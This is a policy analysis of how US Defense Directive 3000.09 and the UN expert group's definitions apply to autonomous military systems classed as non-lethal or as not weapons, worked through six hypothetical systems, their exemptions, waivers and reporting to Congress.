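# Oversight of Military Autonomous Systems Classed as Non-Lethal or as Not Weapons

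## The systems in question and the terms used for them

Autonomous systems are machines and software that carry out a task without step-by-step human control. Armed forces want them for much more than attack. Such systems can drive supply trucks, sort casualties, jam enemy drones or suggest targets to a commander. Rules on military autonomy apply their strictest checks to weapons, and some apply only to weapons that kill. A system classed as non-lethal, or as not a weapon, may therefore get a lighter review than a missile, even if a mistake could kill someone.

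In the United States the central rule is Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which the department issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update it. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or reduce human judgment over the use of force. The deadline fell in early September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text.

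Suppose a driverless army truck is carrying water and ammunition to a forward base when its software misidentifies a figure at the roadside, and the truck kills a pedestrian. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not apply to the truck because it excludes unarmed platforms and, more generally, autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

The exclusion fits the department's purpose in writing the directive, which was to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A truck that runs over and kills a pedestrian has not used force in that sense, so the accident is not an unintended engagement. The definition does not settle whether such accidents deserve less scrutiny than stray shots. If the same truck had a remotely operated machine gun mounted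 on its roof, it would be an armed platform and the directive would cover it, even though the driving software that killed the pedestrian had not changed.

Other rules still apply to the unarmed truck. If its driving software uses AI, the truck is covered by the ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020 for all its AI capabilities. These call for well-defined uses and for testing throughout a system's life. NSPM-11 also calls for testing of the AI that national security agencies adopt. But the truck is not subject to the directive's own requirements, including realistic trials against an enemy who adapts.

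### Three groups that are easy to confuse

The phrase "non-lethal autonomous system" can refer to at least three sorts of thing, and they hurt people in different ways.

Some of these systems are non-lethal weapons. In US usage, this means they are designed to incapacitate while keeping deaths and permanent injuries low, though the risk of death need not be zero. Their operators intend to use force against a target, and people die when that force has a greater effect than they intended or reaches someone else.

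Unarmed platforms are vehicles, aircraft and vessels that carry no weapon and have destinations but no targets. They can kill by collision, by dropping a load in the wrong place, or by failing to deliver blood or ammunition that somebody needed.

Software that is not a weapon can harm people only through a person or another machine that acts on its output, such as a medic who evacuates the wrong casualty first or a commander who approves a strike on the wrong building. "Support system" is a convenient name for both this software and unarmed platforms, which do supply, medical, planning or similar work without being classed as weapons.

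Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomy in weapons, covers non-lethal weapons but not support systems. It also excludes mines, unguided munitions and cyberspace capabilities. Exclusion therefore does not mean that a system is harmless, and some excluded systems are as deadly as any the directive covers.

### Terms for autonomy and force

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A system that a person watches and can stop is still autonomous, and the directive calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target. Many writers describe the same distinctions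 as a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

Whether a munition is semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, so a munition that an operator sends against one is semi-autonomous. A model of tank does not count, so a munition with orders to attack any tank of that model is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case that this distinction leaves unclear. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is hard to say whether the operator or the drones selected those targets.

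Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how it is used as well as on its hardware. The Altius drones made by the defence company Anduril can run a whole mission by themselves, but in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive said an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The drones thus operate as semi-autonomous weapons because their users choose to run them that way, and the users could choose to run them autonomously instead.

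Two further pairs of terms describe how a weapon works and what it targets. Kinetic force works through a projectile, blast or impact, and non-kinetic force works by other means, such as jamming a radio link. Materiel targets are equipment, such as a drone or a radar, as opposed to people. Neither pair corresponds exactly to "lethal" and "non-lethal". A rubber bullet is kinetic but supposedly non-lethal, and jamming is non-kinetic but can cause an aircraft to fall on someone.

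### Six test systems

The six systems below are imaginary, though some have close relatives in service. Each keeps its letter from here on.

- System A is the autonomous supply truck. It plans its own route and drives without a remote operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes unmanned vehicles in Ukraine that already haul supplies and bring out the wounded. Most unmanned systems still need a continuous link to a human operator, and system A does not.

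- System B ranks casualties for evacuation. It takes in vital signs and injury reports and produces an ordered list, which medics follow or overrule. It makes choices about people, some of whom may die because of their place on the list, but none of them is a target.

- System C is a jammer that detects drones, picks which to disable and breaks their control signals, with nobody approving each case. Assume that its owners treat it as a weapon system and use it only against equipment. Demand for counter-drone weapons is strong: Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on a November memo that aims to reform the Pentagon's slow process for approving them.

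- System D is a turret at the gate of a base. It picks out people who cross a line and fires sponge rounds at them, which are blunt projectiles with a soft tip, meant to hurt and deter. Nobody selects the individual person. Its force is kinetic and its targets are human.

- System E is software that merges sensor feeds and ranks possible targets for a commander. The commander decides, and a separate weapon carries out the strike. The nearest real counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which CSIS describes as software built for intelligence and targeting, and which the Pentagon made a formal programme of record in March 2026.

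- System F is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, finds its own target and dives into it. It is here for comparison, as the sort of machine that people usually have in mind when they write rules on autonomous weapons.

Real examples of F are older than the debate about them, but they are hard to identify with certainty. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and attack radar emitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Analysts disagree about the Turkish Kargu-2, which a 2021 United Nations report linked to attacks on retreating forces in Libya; its manufacturer denies that it acted autonomously. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly select and engage targets without an operator. CSIS says the V2U is the closest anyone has come to full autonomy on board a drone and that no one has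 fully achieved it, yet later in the same analysis it refers to Russia "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Since specialists have this much trouble classifying F, the plainest case, there is reason to doubt the labels on systems A to E too.

### Four kinds of rule

Rules on military autonomy differ in the fact about a system that triggers them.

A lethality-based rule applies only to systems designed to kill or, in a broader wording, to systems able to kill. The sponge-round turret and the truck were not designed to kill, but both can, so only the broader wording could cover them.

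A weapon-based rule applies only if a system is a weapon, lethal or not. A targeting-function rule applies if the system itself selects and engages targets. A consequence-based rule varies in strictness with the task a system performs and the harm an error could cause, whatever the system is called. National Security Memorandum-25 was a consequence-based US policy on AI. President Biden signed it in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*. NSPM-11 rescinded it in June 2026.

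The six systems look like this against the four triggers:

| System | Designed to kill? | A weapon? | Selects and engages targets itself? | How an error could kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: supply truck | No | No | No | Collision; supplies that never arrive |
| B: casualty ranking | No | No | No | Late evacuation |
| C: drone jammer | No | Yes | Yes, equipment | Falling drone; loss of friendly signals |
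| D: sponge-round turret | No | Yes | Yes, people | Round to the head or at close range |
| E: target ranking | No | Not on the usual reading | No, a commander decides | Strike on the wrong target |
| F: loitering munition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attack on the wrong people |

People who want to replace labels such as "lethal" or "weapon" often propose "function-based" oversight, a phrase with two meanings. In the narrow sense, it means a targeting-function rule, which covers C, D and F, as a weapon-based rule does, but not the truck or the casualty list. In the broad sense, it means a consequence-based rule, which covers all six systems and may well place stricter requirements on the casualty list than on the jammer. Two officials could therefore both support function-based oversight and still disagree about half the systems in the table.

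CSIS uses both senses in a single paragraph. It calls the directive's definition "functional, not physical" and proposes extending it to any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That is a targeting-function rule, and system E would stay outside it as long as a commander really does decide. In the next sentence, however, CSIS describes the directive as covering any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. Taken literally, that wording would include the truck. CSIS is writing about software that directs strikes and probably did not mean to include trucks, which is a good reason to keep the two senses apart.

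### Where lethality matters in US policy

Many people believe that Directive 3000.09 governs only lethal weapons, and respectable sources encourage this belief. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, states that the directive "defines LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems). The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* describes the policy as requiring human judgment before lethal force, and CSIS also includes "lethal" in the definition.

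The directive uses the term "autonomous weapon system", and its scope clause covers "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic" force. Its main distinction is between weapon systems and other systems, and it relies on the department's dictionary of military terms to define a weapon system. It then classes weapon systems as autonomous or semi-autonomous according to who selects the targets. In the vocabulary above, the directive is a weapon-based rule that contains a targeting-function rule.

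The directive covers the sponge-round turret, contrary to the common belief. The turret also needs senior review, which the directive requires for certain autonomous weapons. Three top defence officials must approve these weapons before development and again before fielding.

Lethality does matter at one point in the directive. An autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review if it applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force and only against materiel. The turret fails two of these three conditions. The jammer meets all three but is still subject to the directive's design and testing requirements.

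The word "lethal" matters more outside the directive. The talks at the United Nations concern lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service describes a US law that requires the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of "lethal autonomous weapon systems". Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could therefore review the turret twice without it ever appearing in that report.

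## How the Pentagon's directive decides which systems need senior approval

To decide whether a new machine needs senior review, an official has to answer four questions: whether it is a weapon system, whether one of the directive's exclusions applies anyway, whether it selects its own targets, and, if it does, whether an exemption covers its intended use. Only the first two questions matter for the supply truck and the casualty list. A system ruled out at either of those two never reaches the senior reviewers, and the directive does not require anyone to tell them it exists.

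### Is it a weapon system?

The directive relies on the DoD Dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which NIST, the US standards agency, reproduces in its glossary entry *Weapons System*. Under this definition, a weapon system is one or more weapons together with the related equipment, materials, services, personnel and means of delivery they need for self-sufficiency. The definition leaves "weapon" undefined and includes many things that few people would call weapons on their own.

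System A, the driverless supply truck, is outside the directive even when it carries artillery shells. The Department of Defense made a separate exclusion for unarmed platforms, which applies with or without a crew on board and at any level of autonomy. The truck qualifies because the shells are cargo and nothing on it can fire them. Without this exclusion, the truck could arguably count as part of a howitzer's weapon system, because a howitzer needs shells to be self-sufficient.

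System B, the casualty-ranking software, falls under a different exclusion because it is not a platform. That exclusion covers autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This is still an easy case, because no weapon needs a casualty list to work.

System E, the target-ranking software, is much harder to classify. The commander's missiles can fly without it, which suggests that it is a separate tool. But if a headquarters has no other practical way to find targets for those missiles, the software looks more like equipment the weapon needs. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system also mentions "cuing potential targets to operators" and prioritising selected targets, which is close to what system E does. However, that wording concerns functions inside a weapon system, so it applies to E only if E already belongs to one.

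People who want the directive to cover such software tend to write as if it does not clearly do so now. CSIS argues that treating the software "kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right would require a new definition. Gallego asked Hegseth how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations, listing the recommendations separately from the weapons.

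The 2012 version of the directive had no exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems, but the Department of Defense applied it only to weapon systems, so a casualty list was outside it too. The 2023 version mostly made that limit explicit. It also widened the exclusion for "unarmed, unmanned platforms" to include unarmed vehicles with a crew, and replaced "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations" with "cyberspace capabilities". It would be odd to read the shorter phrase as covering target-ranking software, which exists to direct strikes on physical targets, though a lawyer might try to argue for that reading.

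### Does it select its own targets?

The jammer, the turret and the loitering munition (systems C, D and F) are all autonomous weapon systems, and no exclusion applies to them. If an operator selected their targets, they would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, however lethal they were. The directive therefore requires senior approval for a turret that fires sponge rounds at people nobody has chosen, but not for a missile that kills everyone in a building an operator has chosen.

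The directive does not require a human to approve each attack, though some specialists have thought it did. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then responsible for requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and commanders can exercise that judgment when they decide where, when and against what to switch a weapon on.

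The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends heavily on how a weapon is intended to be used. It covers only weapons without any mode in which "they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system", and the directive elsewhere requires senior review for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. Yet the directive's flow chart for officials exempts any weapon "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". If an armed service writes into its procedures that an operator will always choose the targets, a drone as capable as Anduril's Altius can plausibly pass as semi-autonomous with its software unchanged. Commanders may not then use it autonomously without senior approval, but this rule governs their conduct and works only if somebody notices a breach.

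The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed not to pick new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 exemption does not repeat this condition. A more general rule partly overlaps with it, requiring a weapon to break off an engagement or get further input from an operator if it cannot finish the engagement as its commander intended.

For system E, this question matters more than the argument over definitions. Even if lawyers decide that the software is part of a weapon system, the combination is semi-autonomous and exempt from review by the three senior officials as long as the commander really does select each target. E would then have to meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic testing, a clear interface, operator training and legal review.

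### The exemptions for autonomous weapons

Three exemptions remain for weapons that do select their own targets, and none of them covers force against people.

Two of the exemptions protect defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down incoming rockets. Both require that an operator be able to step in and end an engagement, and that the weapon engage only equipment. Paragraph 1.2.d(2) covers the defence of bases with people in them and of crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massive attacks. Paragraph 1.2.d(3), added in the 2023 text, covers the defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, and does not require the attack to be either. An army could therefore mount a supervised anti-drone gun on system A without senior review, although the gun would bring the truck under the directive's other rules.

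The 2012 defensive exemption ruled out "selecting humans as targets", while the 2023 version uses the phrase "materiel targets" instead. Neither wording addresses the crew of an aircraft or truck that the weapon engages as equipment, so a weapon can qualify for an anti-materiel exemption and still kill people.

The last exemption, in paragraph 1.2.d(4), covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. It requires neither a supervising operator nor a defensive purpose, so a weapon that qualifies can be used offensively and unsupervised without senior review. This exemption is the most likely to apply to the jammer.

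| System | Does the directive cover it? | Does it need senior review? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supply truck | No | No | It is an unarmed platform |
| B: casualty ranking | No | No | It is not a weapon system |
| C: drone jammer | Yes | Probably not | Its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic, and its targets are equipment |
| D: sponge-round turret | Yes | Yes | It selects people as targets |
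| E: target ranking | Uncertain | No | A commander selects the targets |
| F: loitering munition | Yes | Yes | It selects its own targets, and its force is lethal and kinetic |

The turret would need senior review even if a guard watched it constantly and could stop it at any time, because supervision can exempt only weapons that engage equipment. If the guard had to select each person before the turret fired, the turret would be semi-autonomous and would not need the review. The rounds would be equally dangerous in both cases, so the directive gives far more weight to who chooses the target than to how much harm results.

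The armed services make most of these classifications themselves. An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the policy, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff, advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when a service or agency asks. The under secretary for acquisition must require programmes to document any exemption they rely on, ideally before development and again before fielding. The directive has no such rule for exclusions, so it does not require a programme office to record why it decided that its product is not a weapon system.

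### What the senior reviewers check

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

"Formal development" begins only after early design work, so a team can build and test its first prototypes without senior approval. Fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use, so a service cannot avoid the later review by calling a weapon experimental while troops rely on it.

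The officials must verify the following:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on each engagement | The weapon will keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or seek input | No separate check |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to them | No separate check |
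| Safety and security | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in the environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance, and programmers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate, and the controls are clear, including how to switch functions off |
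| AI | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | Use of the AI will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

An exempt weapon still has to meet most of these standards, because the directive's design and testing rules continue to apply. The services must also ensure that each autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify gets a legal review covering all applicable domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. An exemption removes the requirement for three officials from outside the programme to confirm all this on two separate occasions.

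It also removes the explicit check on risks to people and objects that are not targets. The drafters added this check in 2023, and the directive's general rules contain no exact equivalent. But those rules require weapons to stay within intended areas and to minimise the consequences of failure, so careful programme staff may study the same risks anyway.

Exclusion has much larger consequences, because none of the directive's requirements apply to an excluded system. The supply truck's designers do not have to find out what happens when an enemy moves the road markers or feeds the truck a false position, or show that a soldier at the roadside can switch the truck off. For the casualty list, the most relevant loss may be the requirement to monitor changes in data and use. A model trained on the injuries of young soldiers could perform badly on elderly civilians after an air raid, and the directive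 would not require anyone to watch for this. Other policies may impose similar duties.

One such policy is the set of AI principles, which also underlies the AI checks in senior review. In 2022 the Pentagon chose an office to oversee its responsible use of AI, including these principles. By February 2026 that office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The shortage probably matters more for the truck and the casualty list than for the loitering munition, which must pass many other checks.

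### Non-lethal force that kills

The Pentagon's directive exempts autonomous weapons such as drone jammers from senior review, perhaps because jamming a drone looks like the mildest use of force it covers. But the exemption depends only on the type of force and the target, and a jammer can endanger bystanders.

If system C breaks the control link of a five-kilogram drone 80 metres above a street market, the drone may hover, fly home, carry on or come down, depending on its programming. If it drops freely, it hits the ground at about 140 kilometres an hour, or somewhat less with air resistance. If it is carrying explosives, they are a greater danger to the people in the market than its weight.

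Some jammers also block satellite navigation, whose signals are very weak when they reach the earth. A transmitter strong enough to drown them out for a hostile drone can do the same to other receivers in range. Bystanders such as the pilot of an air ambulance in cloud or the crew of a ship in a narrow channel may lose position data, though in most cases nobody dies. The danger depends on the place, the power of the transmitter and whether the crew has a backup, and the terms "non-lethal" and "non-kinetic" don't describe any of these factors.

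A death would not change the label either, because the directive does not define lethal force and the Pentagon's use of "non-lethal" allows for some deaths. The accident in the market could still count as an unintended engagement, since that term includes unacceptable collateral damage. But the system was exempt from senior review, so the senior reviewers would not have looked for the risk.

### Whether jammers qualify for the exemption

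It is unclear whether paragraph 1.2.d(4) exempts jammers, though most readers assume it does. The exempted force must be "in accordance with DoDD 3000.03E", the policy on non-lethal weapons. That policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013), does not apply to several electronic warfare capabilities, including jamming and electromagnetic interference and intrusion.

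On a strict reading, jammers cannot use the exemption, because a weapon cannot act in accordance with a policy that does not apply to it. The drafting gives this reading some support, because the directive cites 3000.03E with the words "where applicable" when it deals with legal reviews but omits those words from the exemption. Under the strict reading, the exemption could still cover directed-energy weapons, such as a microwave beam that disables a vehicle's electronics. US doctrine treats directed energy as a form of electronic attack, but the list of excluded capabilities does not mention it.

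On a looser reading, the cross-reference means only that a weapon must comply with 3000.03E where that policy applies, and jammers are exempt. The 2012 directive gave "some forms of electronic attack" as its example of what it exempted. The 2023 text drops the example, but the only criterion in its flow chart is whether a weapon applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and the chart does not mention 3000.03E.

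The dates also support the looser reading. The exemption goes back to November 2012, five months before the department issued 3000.03E to replace a 1996 policy on non-lethal weapons. The original cross-reference must have been to the 1996 policy, and the department later updated it in what it called an administrative change. The mismatch may well be an accident, and the drafters probably meant the looser reading, even if the strict one is closer to their words.

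The dispute does not change the outcome for many jammers. If an operator supervises system C while it protects a base against drone swarms, the defensive exemption in paragraph 1.2.d(2) applies regardless of what 3000.03E covers. The dispute matters for a jammer that runs unsupervised, or one that troops take forward to disable the enemy's drones and radars, because only the strict reading requires senior review for those uses.

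A third possibility is that a service regards its jammer as electronic equipment and not as a weapon. The directive would then not apply at all, and the jammer would be exempt from its testing and design rules as well as from senior review. The department's electronic warfare policy would still apply. In that policy, the Department of Defense (2014) cites rules on acquisition, use of the radio spectrum and electromagnetic effects on other equipment. Those rules are relevant to the air ambulance's receiver, but they less obviously protect against a falling drone.

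### How often officials have used the review

There is very little public evidence of how the review works in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet gone through it. Breaking Defense (2023) asked again after the 2023 rewrite but had no reply by publication. In September 2023 a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

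The count may still have been zero after seven years because the services did not want autonomous weapons that need approval, because programme managers avoided a process no one had tried, or because weapons able to act autonomously entered service as semi-autonomous ones. Just Security's account of the Altius makes the last explanation plausible but does not show how common the practice is. Without a later figure, nobody outside the government can tell whether senior review is demanding or whether almost no system has to go through it.

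Commentators disagreed less about the content of the 2023 rewrite than about whether to welcome it. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, and experts told Breaking Defense that the flow chart and the working group would make approval easier to obtain, with no major new limits on development. In the same article, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch objected that the directive "facilitates US development of autonomous weapons systems". Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the department was serious about having policies but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The clarifications presumably helped programmes that had hesitated because the old rules were unclear.

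### Waivers and what Congress learns

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review at the request of any one of the four senior officials involved. The 2012 directive did not allow a waiver to cover the legal review, but the 2023 version allows a waiver of every requirement in the section on senior review, including the two legal checks. Another section requires the services to ensure a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, so the change only allows a waiver to remove the requirement that the senior officials verify that the lawyers have finished before a weapon goes forward.

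Congress has since required the department to report waivers. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the provision in its entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or a successor. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

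This duty is not limited to systems described as lethal, so it would cover a waiver for the sponge-round turret. The same section also requires the annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons to include information on legal reviews.

Section 1061 covers waivers but not the other ways a system can avoid senior review. It requires notice to Congress within a month if the army waives review of an autonomous turret, but not if the army decides that a jammer is exempt or that a piece of targeting software is not a weapon system. A service that wanted to avoid attention would therefore have good reason to prefer a favourable classification to a waiver.

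### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

While the Pentagon was due to rewrite the directive, Hegseth was also speeding up the ordinary approvals that an exempt jammer still needs. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reported that he told approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk in a memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone equipment for US bases, critical infrastructure and other domestic sites. He gave the Pentagon's chief information officer 30 days to review how the department's components request radio spectrum for this equipment and to recommend ways to speed up approval. He also ordered officials to create a single process for authorising tested systems to operate on military networks, aiming to cut the wait from months to weeks or days.

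The memo gave a larger role in safety to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. The task force will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved precautions for weapon safety reviews. This could make reviews better as well as quicker, since a base would no longer start from nothing. But it could also mislead reviewers, since an assessment from a desert base is little help in judging a jammer beside a town, where the hazard depends so much on who lives under the flight path.

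Vincent found that the corrected memo of 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The earlier version sent them through a deputy general counsel responsible for unmanned systems. The correction also deleted a line about coordinating "a fielding review" with that deputy's help. According to a footnote, the changes were made to remove references to the deputy's post, so the fielding review may remain in place, but the new text leaves this unclear.

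Hegseth had a real problem to solve, because unauthorised drones have flown over US bases in growing numbers, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. A jammer that arrives after an attack can't protect anyone from it. Approval will tend to be too slow if officials weigh the harm a bad weapon could do but not the harm of lacking one.

The memo puts pressure on the checks that matter most for system C. If the jammer is exempt from senior review, its remaining safeguards are testing, legal review, safety review and permission to transmit. Officials in charge of several of these now have to explain a refusal as a risk, in places where a falling drone could hit American civilians. As Vincent describes them, neither version of the memo changes Directive 3000.09. An autonomous interceptor that rams drones without supervision would still need senior review because its force is kinetic, though officials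 might read the rule on recording delays as covering the time the review takes.

### The update that the White House ordered

NSPM-11 also requires the department to review the directive every year. Lawfare notes that the 2012 version had a ten-year term, so the annual schedule is a considerable change for programmes that take longer than a year to build a weapon. Section 3(a) of the memorandum gives the update two aims: "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and consistency with the administration's wider AI policy. That policy favours removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also favours AI that is reliable and controllable, so an official could cite it to support either cutting senior review or keeping it.

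On 13 August 2026, three weeks before the update was due, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still dated Directive 3000.09 to 25 January 2023 and recorded no amendment. No newer text is known to have appeared since. The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

For the six systems, small changes of wording could matter more than a new statement of principle. A sentence in paragraph 1.2.d(4) could settle whether jammers are exempt. To settle whether the directive covers target-ranking software, the drafters would have to write their own definition of a weapon system or accept the one the dictionary's editors choose. The truck and the casualty list would stay outside the directive as long as it remained a policy on weapons.

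## Rules that depend on the word "lethal"

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers non-lethal force, and whether it applies to a system depends first on whether the system is a weapon. Other rules depend on whether the force is lethal. The most prominent are the rules for "lethal autonomous weapons systems" that states have been discussing in Geneva since 2014. Some laws on police drones also depend on the word "lethal", and the directive does not affect those laws because it binds only the Defense Department.

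### How the word entered the UN talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers through separate protocols. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, published a report on "lethal autonomous robotics". The report probably used the word "lethal" because Heyns's job was to look into unlawful killing. That November the convention's member states agreed to hold an expert meeting on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and the phrase has stayed in the mandate since.

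States set up a formal expert group in 2016. In 2023 they asked it to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group worked from 2024 under the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch on a "rolling text" of provisional agreements. The mandate never defined "lethal", so the group had to decide whether the word restricted its work to lethal systems or was only part of the topic's name.

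### Two rival definitions

China gave the word real work to do. Its position paper of April 2018 listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It carries enough of a payload to be lethal.
- It acts without human intervention or control for the whole of its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns by itself, in ways that exceed human expectations.

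Hardly any army would want to buy a weapon with all five characteristics in China's definition. A loitering munition with an abort button doesn't meet the third, and one that attacks only tanks doesn't meet the fourth. In the same month, China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Because the definition is so narrow, such a ban would have restricted China very little.

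The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon, without reference to lethality, as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. "Attack" includes neutralising or damaging a target as well as destroying it. In its 2021 position, the ICRC explained that after a person switches the weapon on, its sensors compare what they detect with a general "target profile", and a match triggers the use of force. The ICRC's main objection is that the user therefore does not know exactly whom or what the weapon will strike, or when. This objection applies whether the weapon fires a missile or a sponge round.

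The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by their targeting function, and the group's drafts started close to that definition. The July 2024 version, which the British campaign group Article 36 reproduced in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), described a weapon system that can select and engage a target after activation. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, still did not mention death in its main wording. It added that a system remained covered even if it could be used only "to damage or destroy objects or to cause injury" on a given occasion. At that stage, the word "lethal" in the name had little effect on which systems the text covered.

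### The argument over "lethal force"

Several governments would not accept that, and the dispute peaked in the group's final week, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In den Bosch proposed amending paragraph 25, which describes the weapons, to say that they engage targets "with lethal force". According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair needed the words to get consensus.

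South Korea had asked for them, arguing that the mandate uses "lethal" in its plain meaning. Russia preferred "causing death to a person" but was ready to compromise. Australia wanted the text based on lethality, provided that it still covered lethal weapons even when their use killed no one.

China wanted to go further and limit the paragraph to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate worried that the paragraph would otherwise cover a device meant to mark or light up battlefield targets, because such a device might in extreme circumstances hit and kill somebody. The chair, In den Bosch, replied that a weapon's designers do not control its later use and that their intentions are often unclear. The chair's example was the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which soldiers found to be a superb anti-tank weapon.

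Opponents of the phrase objected that the law of war does not define it. Panama's delegate asked whether an autonomous weapon would fall outside the text if a civilian lost a limb to it but survived. The next day, according to the United Nations transcript, Denmark pointed out that the rules on means and methods of warfare contain no test of lethality. Belgium feared that the words would exclude cyber weapons and "less than lethal weapons", the category that includes system D, the sponge-round turret. Switzerland suggested saying only "with force", which Canada, Norway, Denmark and Belgium were willing to accept, presumably because it would have added no restriction. Belgium remarked that any weapon implies force.

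When pressed by Austria, In den Bosch offered a criminal-law definition of lethal force as force that a reasonable person would think likely to cause death or serious bodily injury. System D would have fitted that definition fairly well, but the group settled on a narrower one.

### What the adopted text covers

The final wording, which appears in legal scholar Aurel Sari's EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers weapons and components that work together and can find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without an operator intervening. It no longer mentions serious injury or uses the undefined phrase "lethal force". The chair had objected to a similar Russian suggestion because nobody knows whether a weapon will kill until after it is used, and the new phrase has the same problem.

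Before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch read out an understanding meant to address this. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. A system's purpose and primary function are irrelevant, and the group had considered proposals framed in those terms but had not adopted them. China therefore got a reference to death, but not the reference to design that would have made it a strict limit.

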